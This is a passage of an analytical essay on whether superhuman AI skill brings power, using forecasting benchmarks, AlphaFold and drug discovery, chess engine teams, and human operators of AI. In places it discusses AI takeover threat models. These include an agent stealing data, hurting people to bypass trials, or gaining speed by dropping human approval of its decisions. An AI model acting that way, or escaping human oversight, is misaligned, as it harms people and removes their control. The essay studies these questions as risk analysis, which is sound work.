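| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the latest season, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be around six points in either direction. The professionals also took the top four individual places, though the number of them in the top ten fell from nine to six in one season.

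The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions.

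AI could be tied with the best people because both have reached the limit of how well anyone can forecast, or because AI is improving steadily and happens to be passing them in 2026. We can't tell which from the scores, because forecasting has no absolute scale. As Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow would not be impressive, so forecasters can only be compared with each other. In October 2025 the superforecasters' average penalty on ForecastBench was 0.081. A perfect forecaster would get about the same penalty on events that each had a 91% chance of happening, but nobody knows whether the events were that uncertain.

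The best evidence for a ceiling comes from *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench. On market questions, forecasters can see the current market price, which serves as a prediction. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Perhaps the price already reflects nearly everything anyone could know about the outcome. But forecasters who stay close to the price will get similar scores whatever their own skill, so a tie is weaker evidence of a ceiling.

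The case that bots will overtake human forecasters rests on how fast they have improved. They were 20 points behind in spring 2025 and about one point behind a year later. *AI is not normal technology* cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027, about a year later than it apparently did. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that he had doubted language models could compete but now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the answer, but if he was already working with it when he was doubtful, he had the same stake then.

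The rise from spring to summer 2026 was too small to be significant, and one flat season isn't enough to establish a limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not failed yet. It will have failed if the bots are clearly ahead after another year or two of questions without a visible market price. If they stay level while the underlying models keep improving at other tasks, a limit near the best human performance will look much more likely.

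Even a clear lead in forecasting would be only weak evidence about power. Most of these questions are about what will happen, whereas an agent has to know what will happen if it acts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on "if" questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters in November 2026.

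Such questions are hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the real distribution of results. They use these results as the answers in a test of something broader than skill at games.

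### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that greater intelligence makes an agent much more persuasive. They point out that it can be little help in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. If the other side has a strong interest in refusing and little interest in arguments, the cleverer party may have no way to persuade them.

*AI is not normal technology* counters with a controlled study from 2025, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents most of the time in one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the person. This is good evidence that an AI can beat ordinary people at changing opinions, but a listener gives up almost nothing by changing an opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised a similar set of tests for this reason. Some of those tests only measured what people believed after a conversation, and others measured whether people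 would make a small sacrifice, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

The same essay mentions suicides and a plot against Queen Elizabeth II that followed conversations with chatbots. These people acted seriously against their own interests, but the cases don't measure the chatbots' skill, because nobody knows what would have happened without them and the systems were not especially capable. Better evidence would be an experiment where stronger models get more people to accept a real loss than weaker models or trained human persuaders do.

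In persuasion, the number of attempts could matter more than great skill. A persuader who succeeds with only one person in a thousand would still win over 10,000 people by talking to ten million. This could help an AI a great deal if it needed any hundred helpers, but not if it needed the agreement of one particular official.

### Mathematics without noise

Mathematics meets both conditions for a rich domain. Nobody can search all possible proofs, and we usually can't rule out in advance that a cleverer mathematician could find a short one. But mathematics involves no luck, and a correct proof stays correct.

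AI has gone well past the best people on some of these problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *AI is not normal technology* cites this result as evidence that AI can do original work. Alexander says even the best forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Alexander's example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems listed in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize.

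These results are hard to reconcile with a commenter's suggestion to Yudkowsky that the value of intelligence may run out sooner in complex domains. Mathematics is far more complex than chess, and the returns to skill did not run out at the level of the best people. The results also show that Barak and Edelman's horizon argument is really about noise. One reader objected to Barak and Edelman that science involves long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, one of the Millennium Problems, long before anybody knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

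A long proof is manageable because mathematicians can check it as they go. A plan of 1,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, will almost certainly fail if a single mistake ruins it. If the planner notices each mistake immediately and can retry the step, completing all 1,000 steps takes about 1,010 attempts on average. Barak and Edelman note that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. They use this to argue that people could supervise a more intelligent AI, but it also explains why more intelligence helps so much in mathematics.

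### What the return to skill depends on

The value of extra skill seems to depend less on how complicated a domain is than on a few specific features. One is how far the best current performance is from the best possible. A route through the world's cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length leaves almost no room for improvement, while an unproved theorem may leave a lot. Another feature is how much of the result depends on things nobody can find out in time to act on them.

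Skill also matters more when mistakes are easy to find and correct, which is true of a failed proof but not of a lost war. It matters more over repeated contests too, as long as they are reasonably independent and no single loss is fatal. When success requires other people's cooperation, a skilled persuader does better if many different people could provide it.

By these standards, skill should matter more in breaking into computers than in governing a country. An attacker can often practise on a copy of the software, test each step, try many targets and succeed by finding a single mistake that the defenders missed. A politician faces events that nobody can rehearse, and may have to win over particular opponents who want the politician to fail. Barak and Edelman similarly expect AI to surpass people at hacking but to have little advantage as a leader.

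People can change some of these features. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to produce more software with a mathematical proof that certain attacks can't succeed. Even a brilliant attacker would then have fewer flaws to exploit, though they could still try to deceive the software's users. An AI could also make its own task easier by copying a rival's system and practising on it in private.

Narayanan's knowledge limit is different, because better reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Skill does help researchers choose which experiments to run and learn more from each one. But if every experiment takes a year, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait a year for each result.

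## Why did predicting protein structures not bring control over medicine?

AlphaFold is a better test than Stockfish of what superhuman skill at one task brings in the wider world, because the shape of a protein matters to anyone trying to design a drug, while a winning chess move changes nothing outside the game. Millions of researchers and a company with its own drug programmes got access to that skill. Five years later, AlphaFold had changed what biologists study, but it had not given anyone control over which medicines exist or who gets them.

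### The 2020 result

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked research groups to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. One of its main scores is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that the prediction places close to their real positions. The assessors treat a prediction that scores 90 as equal in accuracy to a laboratory measurement. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

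Laboratories were already that accurate, so AlphaFold's advantage over people was mostly speed and price. Measuring one structure can take months or years and cost around $100,000. In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later it had released more than 200 million. DeepMind counts over 3 million researchers who have used the database (*AlphaFold*, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025).

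### What changed in the laboratories

The best evidence that AlphaFold caused new research comes from a comparison between two groups of proteins. Hill and Stein studied about 547,000 well-documented proteins. Around 8% already had a measured structure, so the predictions added little to what biologists knew about them. For the others, AlphaFold often supplied the first structure anyone had seen. If AlphaFold led to more research, papers about these unsolved proteins should have grown faster than papers about the solved ones after the release, but not before it. The relative growth is

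(*U*₁ / *U*₀) / (*S*₁ / *S*₀) − 1

where *U*₀ and *U*₁ are the yearly numbers of papers about unsolved proteins before and after the release, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the same numbers for solved proteins. For example, if papers about solved proteins grew by 10% and papers about unsolved ones by 34%, the relative growth would be about 22%.

Hill and Stein estimate that after AlphaFold's release, the number of papers about unsolved proteins grew by 16% to 25% relative to papers about solved ones, depending on how they count papers that cover several proteins. By 2024, the increase was 35% to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and by 2024 papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. Together, these findings make a causal effect quite convincing. However, the estimate is relative, so some of the growth may come from researchers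 shifting their attention away from solved proteins.

Hill and Stein then made the same comparison for an early step in drug discovery, laboratory tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no significant change. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of these tests private, so Hill and Stein could have missed a modest increase.

Biologists also kept measuring structures about as fast as before, and many used AlphaFold to help. The most common laboratory method is easier if researchers can start from a similar structure. In cases where no similar structure had been measured, researchers who reported their starting point named an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time by the end of the period.

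Laboratories adopted AlphaFold 2 quickly. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026), Sun, Choi and Yin linked 20.5% of the structures that laboratories deposited in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold 2. For structures measured with electron microscopes, the figure was 38.7%. They also found that, before AlphaFold 2, the share of researchers' chosen proteins that were unlike any in the public archive was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

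The 4.4-point figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check. But Sun and colleagues found that the change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold gave confident predictions, and that papers not citing AlphaFold showed no comparable change. A cause unrelated to AlphaFold would probably not have produced that pattern.

The largest numbers come from weaker evidence. In *AI in Science*, a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more measured structures. Papers linked to it were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but there was no significant increase for the researchers or laboratories themselves. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. Ampudia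 Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish strict causal links, because productive researchers may be quicker to take up new tools.

A 45% to 49% increase among adopters can be consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that the total hardly changed. Suppose a fifth of the structures in 2024 came from researchers whom AlphaFold had made 47% more productive. Without it, the total would have been only about 6% lower, a difference that ordinary variation could hide. The adopters may also have been more productive anyway, in which case AlphaFold's effect on the total was even smaller.

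### From a structure to a medicine

Hill and Stein divide the path from a protein to an approved drug into four steps. Biologists first have to show that the protein plays a part in a disease, for instance by disabling its gene and seeing what happens to a cell. Chemists then look for a small molecule that binds to the protein and adjust it until it binds well. Next, researchers test in animals how the body absorbs and breaks down the molecule, and what dose is harmful. Finally, a company tests the drug on people and asks a regulator to approve it. The whole path usually takes ten to fifteen years.

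A protein's structure is most useful in the second step. Chemists can use it to simulate which molecules might fit the protein before they buy or make any, and to see where changing a molecule might improve the fit. It can also help a little in the first step by suggesting what the protein does.

The HIV drug saquinavir shows how much besides a protein's structure is needed to produce a drug. When researchers published the structure of an HIV enzyme in 1989, biologists already knew that the virus could not produce infectious particles without the enzyme. The enzyme had a well-defined site that a molecule could block, and chemists designed molecules to fit it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved saquinavir in 1995, six years after the structure was published. Hill and Stein credit this unusual speed to the quicker reviews that regulators introduced during the AIDS epidemic.

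For most proteins whose first structure came from AlphaFold, nobody has done the equivalent of the early HIV work. Hill and Stein think this may be why drug testing on these proteins did not increase. They cite an estimate that counts against another explanation, that laboratories had already measured all the proteins worth targeting: drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. If Hill and Stein are right, the new basic research may lead to drug programmes later.

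### Do predicted structures help find drugs?

Even in the second step, an accurate structure is not enough. Chemists use docking programs, which fit molecules into a protein's structure and score each fit. *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?* tested docking on a large family of receptors that many drugs act on. AlphaFold 2 predicted the pockets where drugs bind almost as accurately as experiments measure them. But a docking program predicted how drugs sit in those pockets no better with AlphaFold's structures than with those from older prediction methods, and much worse than with measured structures.

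Small errors in a predicted structure matter a lot in drug discovery. *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* reports that docking programs positioned known drug molecules correctly about 20% of the time with AlphaFold 2 structures and about 40% with measured ones. AlphaFold places a protein's main chain well but is less reliable about the small groups of atoms that stick out from it, and a misplaced group can block the pocket where a drug would bind. It also tends to predict the shape a protein has when nothing is bound to it, but many proteins change shape when a drug binds.

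Sometimes the docking program is the problem. *Benchmarking AlphaFold-enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery* measured how well docking distinguishes compounds that act on bacterial proteins from compounds that don't. On its scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.48 with AlphaFold's structures and 0.46 with structures measured in the laboratory. Better structure prediction could not have helped much, since docking did no better than guessing even with the measured structures.

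Those tests all used molecules whose behaviour chemists already knew. Searches for new molecules have gone better. In *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1*, chemists used predicted structures of a brain receptor called TAAR1 to choose molecules to test. Of these, 60% worked, more than twice the share they got with an older kind of predicted structure. One of the best had effects like those of an antipsychotic drug in rodents. A later search, described in *Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists*, used the measured structure and almost the same docking program. A smaller share of its molecules worked, though the best bound about as strongly.

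One target isn't conclusive, but *Discovery of Novel Chemotype LRRK2 Inhibitors Through AlphaFold2-Generated Structure-Based Docking Screen* reports the same general pattern of poor results on known molecules and some successes in new searches. The TAAR1 chemists had the advantage of already knowing some molecules that act on TAAR1. They generated many predicted structures and kept those that best separated these molecules from decoys. A protein that nobody has studied may have no such molecules to check against, so AlphaFold is hardest to use for drug design on the proteins where its predictions are most novel.

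### Drugs in trials by late 2026

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) in November. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda has tested on nearly 3,000 patients in its final trials. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the pill completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival pill of the same type. The FDA should decide in March 2027. Zasocitinib's status as an AI drug is disputable because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

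Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has a stronger claim to the label. In September, its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced the first dose in a phase 3 trial, usually the last phase before a company applies for approval. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and measure how much lung capacity they lose over 52 weeks, a period that a better molecule would not shorten.

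Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. The company has raised $7.7 billion (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026) but has not started a clinical trial. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the latest $5 billion in November, it described its results as positive but preclinical, meaning that they came before any tests in people.

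In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), Bilodeau notes that AI-discovered drugs have so far passed phase 1 trials more often than other drugs, but that this advantage may not last in later phases. Some have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial.

Passing phase 1 more often has a limited effect, because most drugs already pass it. AIAIAI.FYI gives FDA pass rates of about 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25% to 30% for phase 3. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 6% to 7% of drugs pass all three phases. If every drug passed phase 1 and nothing else changed, that would rise to only 8% to 10%. Phase 1 mostly checks safety and dose, while many drugs fail later because they don't help patients enough. This can happen even when a drug fits its protein perfectly, if that protein was the wrong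 one to target.

### A bottleneck calculation

A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a step takes up a share *p* of a programme's time, and a new tool makes that step *k* times faster. The whole programme then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

If finding protein structures takes 5% of a drug programme's time and AlphaFold makes it instant, *p*/*k* is zero and the programme speeds up by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A drug that would have taken twelve years takes about eleven years and five months. The 5% is only an illustration, but with that share, no improvement in structure prediction, however superhuman, could raise the factor further.

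The saving in money may be even smaller. Bilodeau cites an estimate that a drug can cost $2.6 billion to develop. Even measuring a hundred structures at $100,000 each would cost about 0.4% of that.

A general AI agent could work on more of the steps, including choosing proteins to target, designing molecules, planning experiments, running automated laboratories and writing the application to the regulator. Suppose trials and review take half of the twelve years, and the agent makes everything else ten times faster. The overall speedup is then 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and the drug takes six years and seven months. If everything else became instant, it would still take six years. Saquinavir took about that long, with 1990s science and regulators in a hurry. Changing the rules for trials might therefore save as much time as doing all the other work instantly.

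This calculation is based on time saved, so it leaves out two other ways to gain from better tools. First, a tool can make work possible that nobody would otherwise have started. The growth in research on unsolved proteins suggests that AlphaFold did this.

It also treats each drug separately, although an agent could run many programmes at once and might choose better drugs to test. If it doubled the pass rates in phases 2 and 3, the same number of trials would produce four times as many successful drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Nobody has shown that an AI can do this, but a general agent would have the most to gain from raising pass rates, and a system that only predicts structures can contribute little to that.

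### Why did control not follow?

AlphaFold may not have brought control over medicine because it lacks agency, because there were bottlenecks elsewhere, because DeepMind gave the predictions away, or because its owner never wanted that control. A drug programme that began with the first predictions in July 2021 and took the usual ten to fifteen years would end between 2031 and 2036. Under any of these explanations, it was therefore almost certain that no such programme would have produced an approved drug by 2026, so the lack of one does little to help choose between them. The research data are more informative because they cover steps that could already have changed.

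Those data fit the bottleneck explanation best. Basic research, which needs little besides a structure and a biologist interested in it, grew. There was no clear change in drug testing, which also needs evidence that the protein matters in a disease. The other three explanations don't obviously predict this difference, since the model, its owner and the free database were the same for both kinds of work.

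A general agent would avoid some of these bottlenecks. It could look for the missing evidence about diseases itself, although cells and animals would still take time to grow. But it could not find out in a week what a drug does to patients over a year. Perhaps a good enough simulation of the human body could eventually replace some trials, but showing that its predictions were reliable would first require data from patients.

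AlphaFold's lack of agency explains less than it seems to. An AI agent with access to money and software might choose a disease, hire a chemist and apply for a trial, but Isomorphic Labs could do all of that from the start and had still not begun a trial five years later. This comparison treats an operator's agency as a substitute for an AI's own, which may not be fair. The company has also been adding AI agents, which it says reason about complex biological systems. Even with them it has not yet begun a trial, though it does not say how long it has used them.

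DeepMind surely gave up some revenue with the free release. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, the release reportedly caused friction inside Google, because AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue. Hill and Stein's data allow a rough estimate of how much money was at stake. Laboratories deposited about 8,500 distinct protein structures a year between 2017 and early 2024, which at $100,000 each would have cost around $850 million a year. A company that sold predictions as a replacement could have become rich, but $850 million is only a third of what one new drug can cost to develop. The estimate leaves out what people might have paid for structures that were too expensive to measure. It also assumes that buyers would have accepted predictions instead of measurements, which most have not done even though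 the predictions are free.

DeepMind's owner has since tried keeping its best tools to itself. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its private drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as 2024's AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and drug molecules fit together. It is too early to know what effect the secrecy will have. If the company's drugs pass trials far more often than its competitors' do over the next decade, free release will be a more plausible explanation for why AlphaFold brought its owner so little power.

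A general agent could keep its discoveries secret unless its owner made it publish them, but secrecy might protect its lead for only a few years at most if the discoveries were as easy to reproduce as AlphaFold 3, which independent groups have already built their own versions of. An agent in medicine would also need data that others keep secret. Even the well-funded Isomorphic Labs works with the drug company MSD, which contributes its own private data, according to *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026). An agent would have to buy such data, bargain for it, steal it or spend years producing its own.

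DeepMind showed little sign of wanting to control medicine. It gave away 200 million structures, and in 2026 it dissolved the team that had made them. Alphabet wants to profit from drugs, as its investment in Isomorphic Labs shows, but that is a much smaller ambition. A more ruthless owner would probably have earned more, but it would still have had to run the same trials and then persuade regulators to approve its drugs, doctors to prescribe them and insurers to pay for them.

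AlphaFold had no goals, so it is no evidence about whether a general agent would want more than its owner does. An agent's goals would also affect which bottlenecks it faced. Trials slow down anyone who has to prove that a drug is safe and effective, but an agent that sought power by other means, or was willing to hurt people, would have no reason to wait for them. DeepMind seems to have considered harmful uses when it built its database, since Hill and Stein mention that it left out viral proteins for safety reasons.

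## Did human operators already supply the missing agency?

AlphaFold's owner and users had much of what AlphaFold lacked, and defenders of the inference from narrow AI think this is true of narrow systems in general. They argue that a system and its operator together have goals, a world model and the means to act. If superhuman skill brought power when combined with these, they say, some operator should have gained that power by now.

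We have seen people direct many narrow skills, and most of those skills gave them modest power. The operator reply is that skills directed by a machine would therefore give modest power too. This inference works only if human direction is a good substitute for machine direction and the skills operators have had so far resemble those of a general agent.

### People with tools against AI agents

Two essays apply the same idea to the future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, points out that "human level" rises as people get better tools. An AI agent making art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist with an image generator. If people always have tool versions of whatever agents can do, agents may never have an overwhelming advantage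 at important tasks. Grace does not claim that people with tools would do better than agents, only that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent by other means, such as subsidising human involvement.

Grace allows that agents would have some advantages. Some abilities may exist only in agents, if training a capable enough system always produces one. An agent also has the final goal available at every step, unlike a tool that does one part of a job. And using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. Somebody who is quick at mental arithmetic will compare prices all the way round a supermarket, while most people won't bother to get out a calculator. But when the same people are buying a house, fetching the calculator adds almost no effort. Grace therefore expects agents to be ahead mainly in fast interactions, and thinks people with tools might still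 do most of the large, one-off tasks, such as advanced science.

Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. They expect AI's advantage to be largest in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, and smallest in long-term strategy. They argue that a powerful AI with long-term goals could take control only if it were far more useful in several key domains than AI with short-term goals, because people will by then have the short-term kind to help them.

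Barak and Edelman describe two ways to use AI for strategy. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its suggestions in terms that a leader can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase the company's market share. An AI chief executive follows a plan that has no short explanation and succeeds only if the company sticks with it, so the company would have to trust the AI blindly. They compare such a plan to a queen sacrifice in chess that nobody can justify without an enormous tree of moves and replies. They see little or no evidence that plans like this would work in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible board would accept one.

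### When people stopped helping chess engines

Chess players have been directing engines for almost thirty years. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, each consulting an engine, drew a six-game match in León, Spain. From 2005 to 2008, eight online tournaments allowed any combination of people and software, a format called freestyle chess. Two amateurs who were good at handling chess software won the first tournament against a field that included grandmasters, so directing an engine was evidently a different skill from playing chess.

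*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, compares these tournaments with games between engines. Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half of any list of the best performances. When Regan ranked them by how often the moves agreed with Stockfish's choice, freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, freestyle players took slightly fewer than half. However, the engines that did best on this second measure had more thinking time.

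The difference between the two rankings hints that people made rare but large mistakes. If *m* is the share of moves that agree with Stockfish, and *c* is the average loss on the other moves, the average error is (1 − *m*)*c*. A team that agrees more often but has the same average error must therefore lose more per move when it disagrees. This is no more than a hint, because Regan's lists cover only the best performances.

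Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) says people could steer the engine away from unpromising lines, manage its time, and prepare traps for the opening moves stored in the opponent's program. They could also run several engines and have them look more closely at positions where they disagreed. All of this takes time. Players on a computer chess forum thought that by 2013 people might no longer add anything in ninety-minute games, though they still did at a day per move. In games of thirty or sixty seconds, people had been useless for years.

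Gwern puts the change earlier, writing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that from around 2007 wins in this kind of chess came increasingly from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. According to Marginal Revolution, the best teams were still ahead of engines in 2008. Both could be right, since a team that is stronger than an engine alone can still lose to another team through a human mistake. By 2017 even the best teams were struggling. In a freestyle tournament that year, an engine playing alone finished first, and the highest-placed team with a person in it came third.

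A simple model explains why people stopped helping. Suppose the engine picks a bad move in a share *e* of positions. The person notices a bad move with probability *h*, and wrongly rejects a good one with probability *a*. If every mistake costs the same, and the person always finds a good replacement for a bad move, the person helps only while

*e* · *h* > (1 − *e*) · *a*

If an engine is wrong 5% of the time and a person notices half of its mistakes, the person improves its play only if they reject fewer than about one good move in 38, or roughly one per game. If the engine improves until it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the limit falls to about one good move in 400, or one every ten games. A person who helped the weaker engine may therefore make the stronger one play worse, even if their own skill hasn't changed. More thinking time helps because the person can check each objection before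 acting on it.

Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that they know of no major tournament for human–engine teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would be superfluous. This doesn't bother them much, because they consider winning a chess game a short-term goal, and they expect machines to be better at those.

People should have lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have a day or more per move on average. Its international federation allows engines even in the world championship, and the great majority of top games are drawn. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports on an event in which seven players met each other twice between August 2022 and June 2026. They played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. Some players still finished so level that the organisers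 needed an extra tie-break.

That doesn't prove people now add nothing. Everyone in these events has an engine and no engine enters alone, so we can't see how a player who always copied the engine's first suggestion would have scored. Draws also make differences in strength hard to see, as they do between top engines.

Team chess supports the operator reply less than it seems to, even for the years when people were useful. The engine already had the goal of winning the game and could choose any legal move. People supplied a second opinion about moves, which is skill rather than agency. They exercised agency when they entered the tournament, bought the computer and chose the engine, and no engine has taken over any of that. So chess shows that people can become the weak part of a team in making single decisions, but it gives no evidence about whether a person can set goals for years as well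 as a machine could.

### The cost of asking a person

Gwern uses "tool AI" for a system that only gives people information to act on, and "agent AI" for one that acts by itself. He argues that competition will favour agents, partly because people are slow. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the speed of those decisions.

The same limit applies in a conflict. To see what happens as AI improves, suppose an AI that defends a computer network needs 50 minutes to work out its response to an attack, and a person needs 10 minutes to approve it.

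| Speed of the AI | Time with approval | Time without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 times faster | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

Removing the approval step makes the original AI respond 1.2 times as fast and the fastest version 21 times as fast, because the person takes ten minutes whichever version is used. How well people have directed slow tools is therefore a poor guide to how well they could direct fast ones.

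Having humans approve each of an AI's decisions also takes many people. An AI that handles a case every half minute gets through 2,880 a day, while a person who needs ten minutes for each can approve 48 in an eight-hour shift, so keeping up with one copy of the AI would take 60 people. Gwern gives the example of the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. He saw signs that the pressure was leading people to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. People who mostly approve what a machine suggests also lose the skill to notice when it is wrong.

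Grace's calculator is a good answer for some of these cases. In a ten-year drug programme, it hardly matters if somebody spends ten days choosing which protein to target. People also don't have to approve every step. A trading firm can let its software buy and sell within limits that people set in advance. The firm then gets most of the speed, and people still choose the goals. Many systems could work this way, somewhere between Gwern's two types. But the limits only help if people can foresee what the software might do wrong. At the trading firm Knight Capital, faulty software ran up huge losses before the staff could work out the problem.

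Organisations are also much less limited than a single operator. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. On this view, human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, so a somewhat superhuman agent should be compared with a whole society rather than with one person. I find this a convincing reason to doubt that a single agent slightly cleverer than a person would quickly outdo everyone. It is less convincing for many agents, which could also share what they learn. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

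One published response to Grace goes further on speed, arguing that if machines can reason as well as people and perhaps a hundred times faster, people will no longer set the pace of technological progress. That is probably right for software and mathematics. But in medicine, as the long trials show, much of the delay has nothing to do with how fast anyone thinks.

### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. For example, suppose someone wants to find the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Picking doses at random takes about a thousand tests. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only about ten, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of *ε* falls from about 1/*ε* to about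 log₂(1/*ε*).

Go programs also gained in this way. An early version of AlphaGo learned to predict the moves in a fixed collection of human games. It later went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games.

This argument weakens the operator reply less than Gwern's argument about speed does. A person can halve the range of doses as well as any machine, so choosing tests well greatly reduces the number needed, whether a person or a machine chooses them. Biologists who pick the next protein to measure do much the same for AlphaFold's successors. The machine has a clear advantage only when there are too many choices for people to make, as in the millions of games that AlphaZero played in training. AlphaZero's operators already benefited from that learning, because the finished program included it.

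Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions, though he adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out trust. Grace argues that people who can't verify what an agent will do have reason to prefer a slightly worse combination of people and tools, much as an employer may prefer someone who predictably follows the rules.

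Barak and Edelman's scenario of a human chief executive depends on that preference lasting. *Tools want to become agents* suggests why it might not. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they have. The AI is itself one of their most valuable resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act as an agent. The AI could recommend this without any ambition of its own, simply because the recommendation is correct. AI companies have made a similar decision for commercial reasons. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that they are making their systems more agent-like because users want it. By late 2026, the leading models do much of their work as agents.

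### Which operators could have gained power?

Most people who own a chess engine want to play better chess. We shouldn't expect even a much stronger engine to make them powerful, because winning at chess doesn't help anyone take over a company or a country. The operator reply therefore fails for chess engines, whether or not human direction is a good substitute for agency in the AI itself.

The commenter on *The bullseye framework* who listed the skills needed for conquest also thought that taking control from people overlaps a lot with running a multinational corporation. The author replied that an agent would need to be close to the best at every relevant skill, which is very unlikely, since no person is. A company avoids this problem by hiring a different specialist for each skill and giving each the best tools. This gives operators an advantage over a single agent with uneven skills,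 though people who control several AI systems could combine them too.

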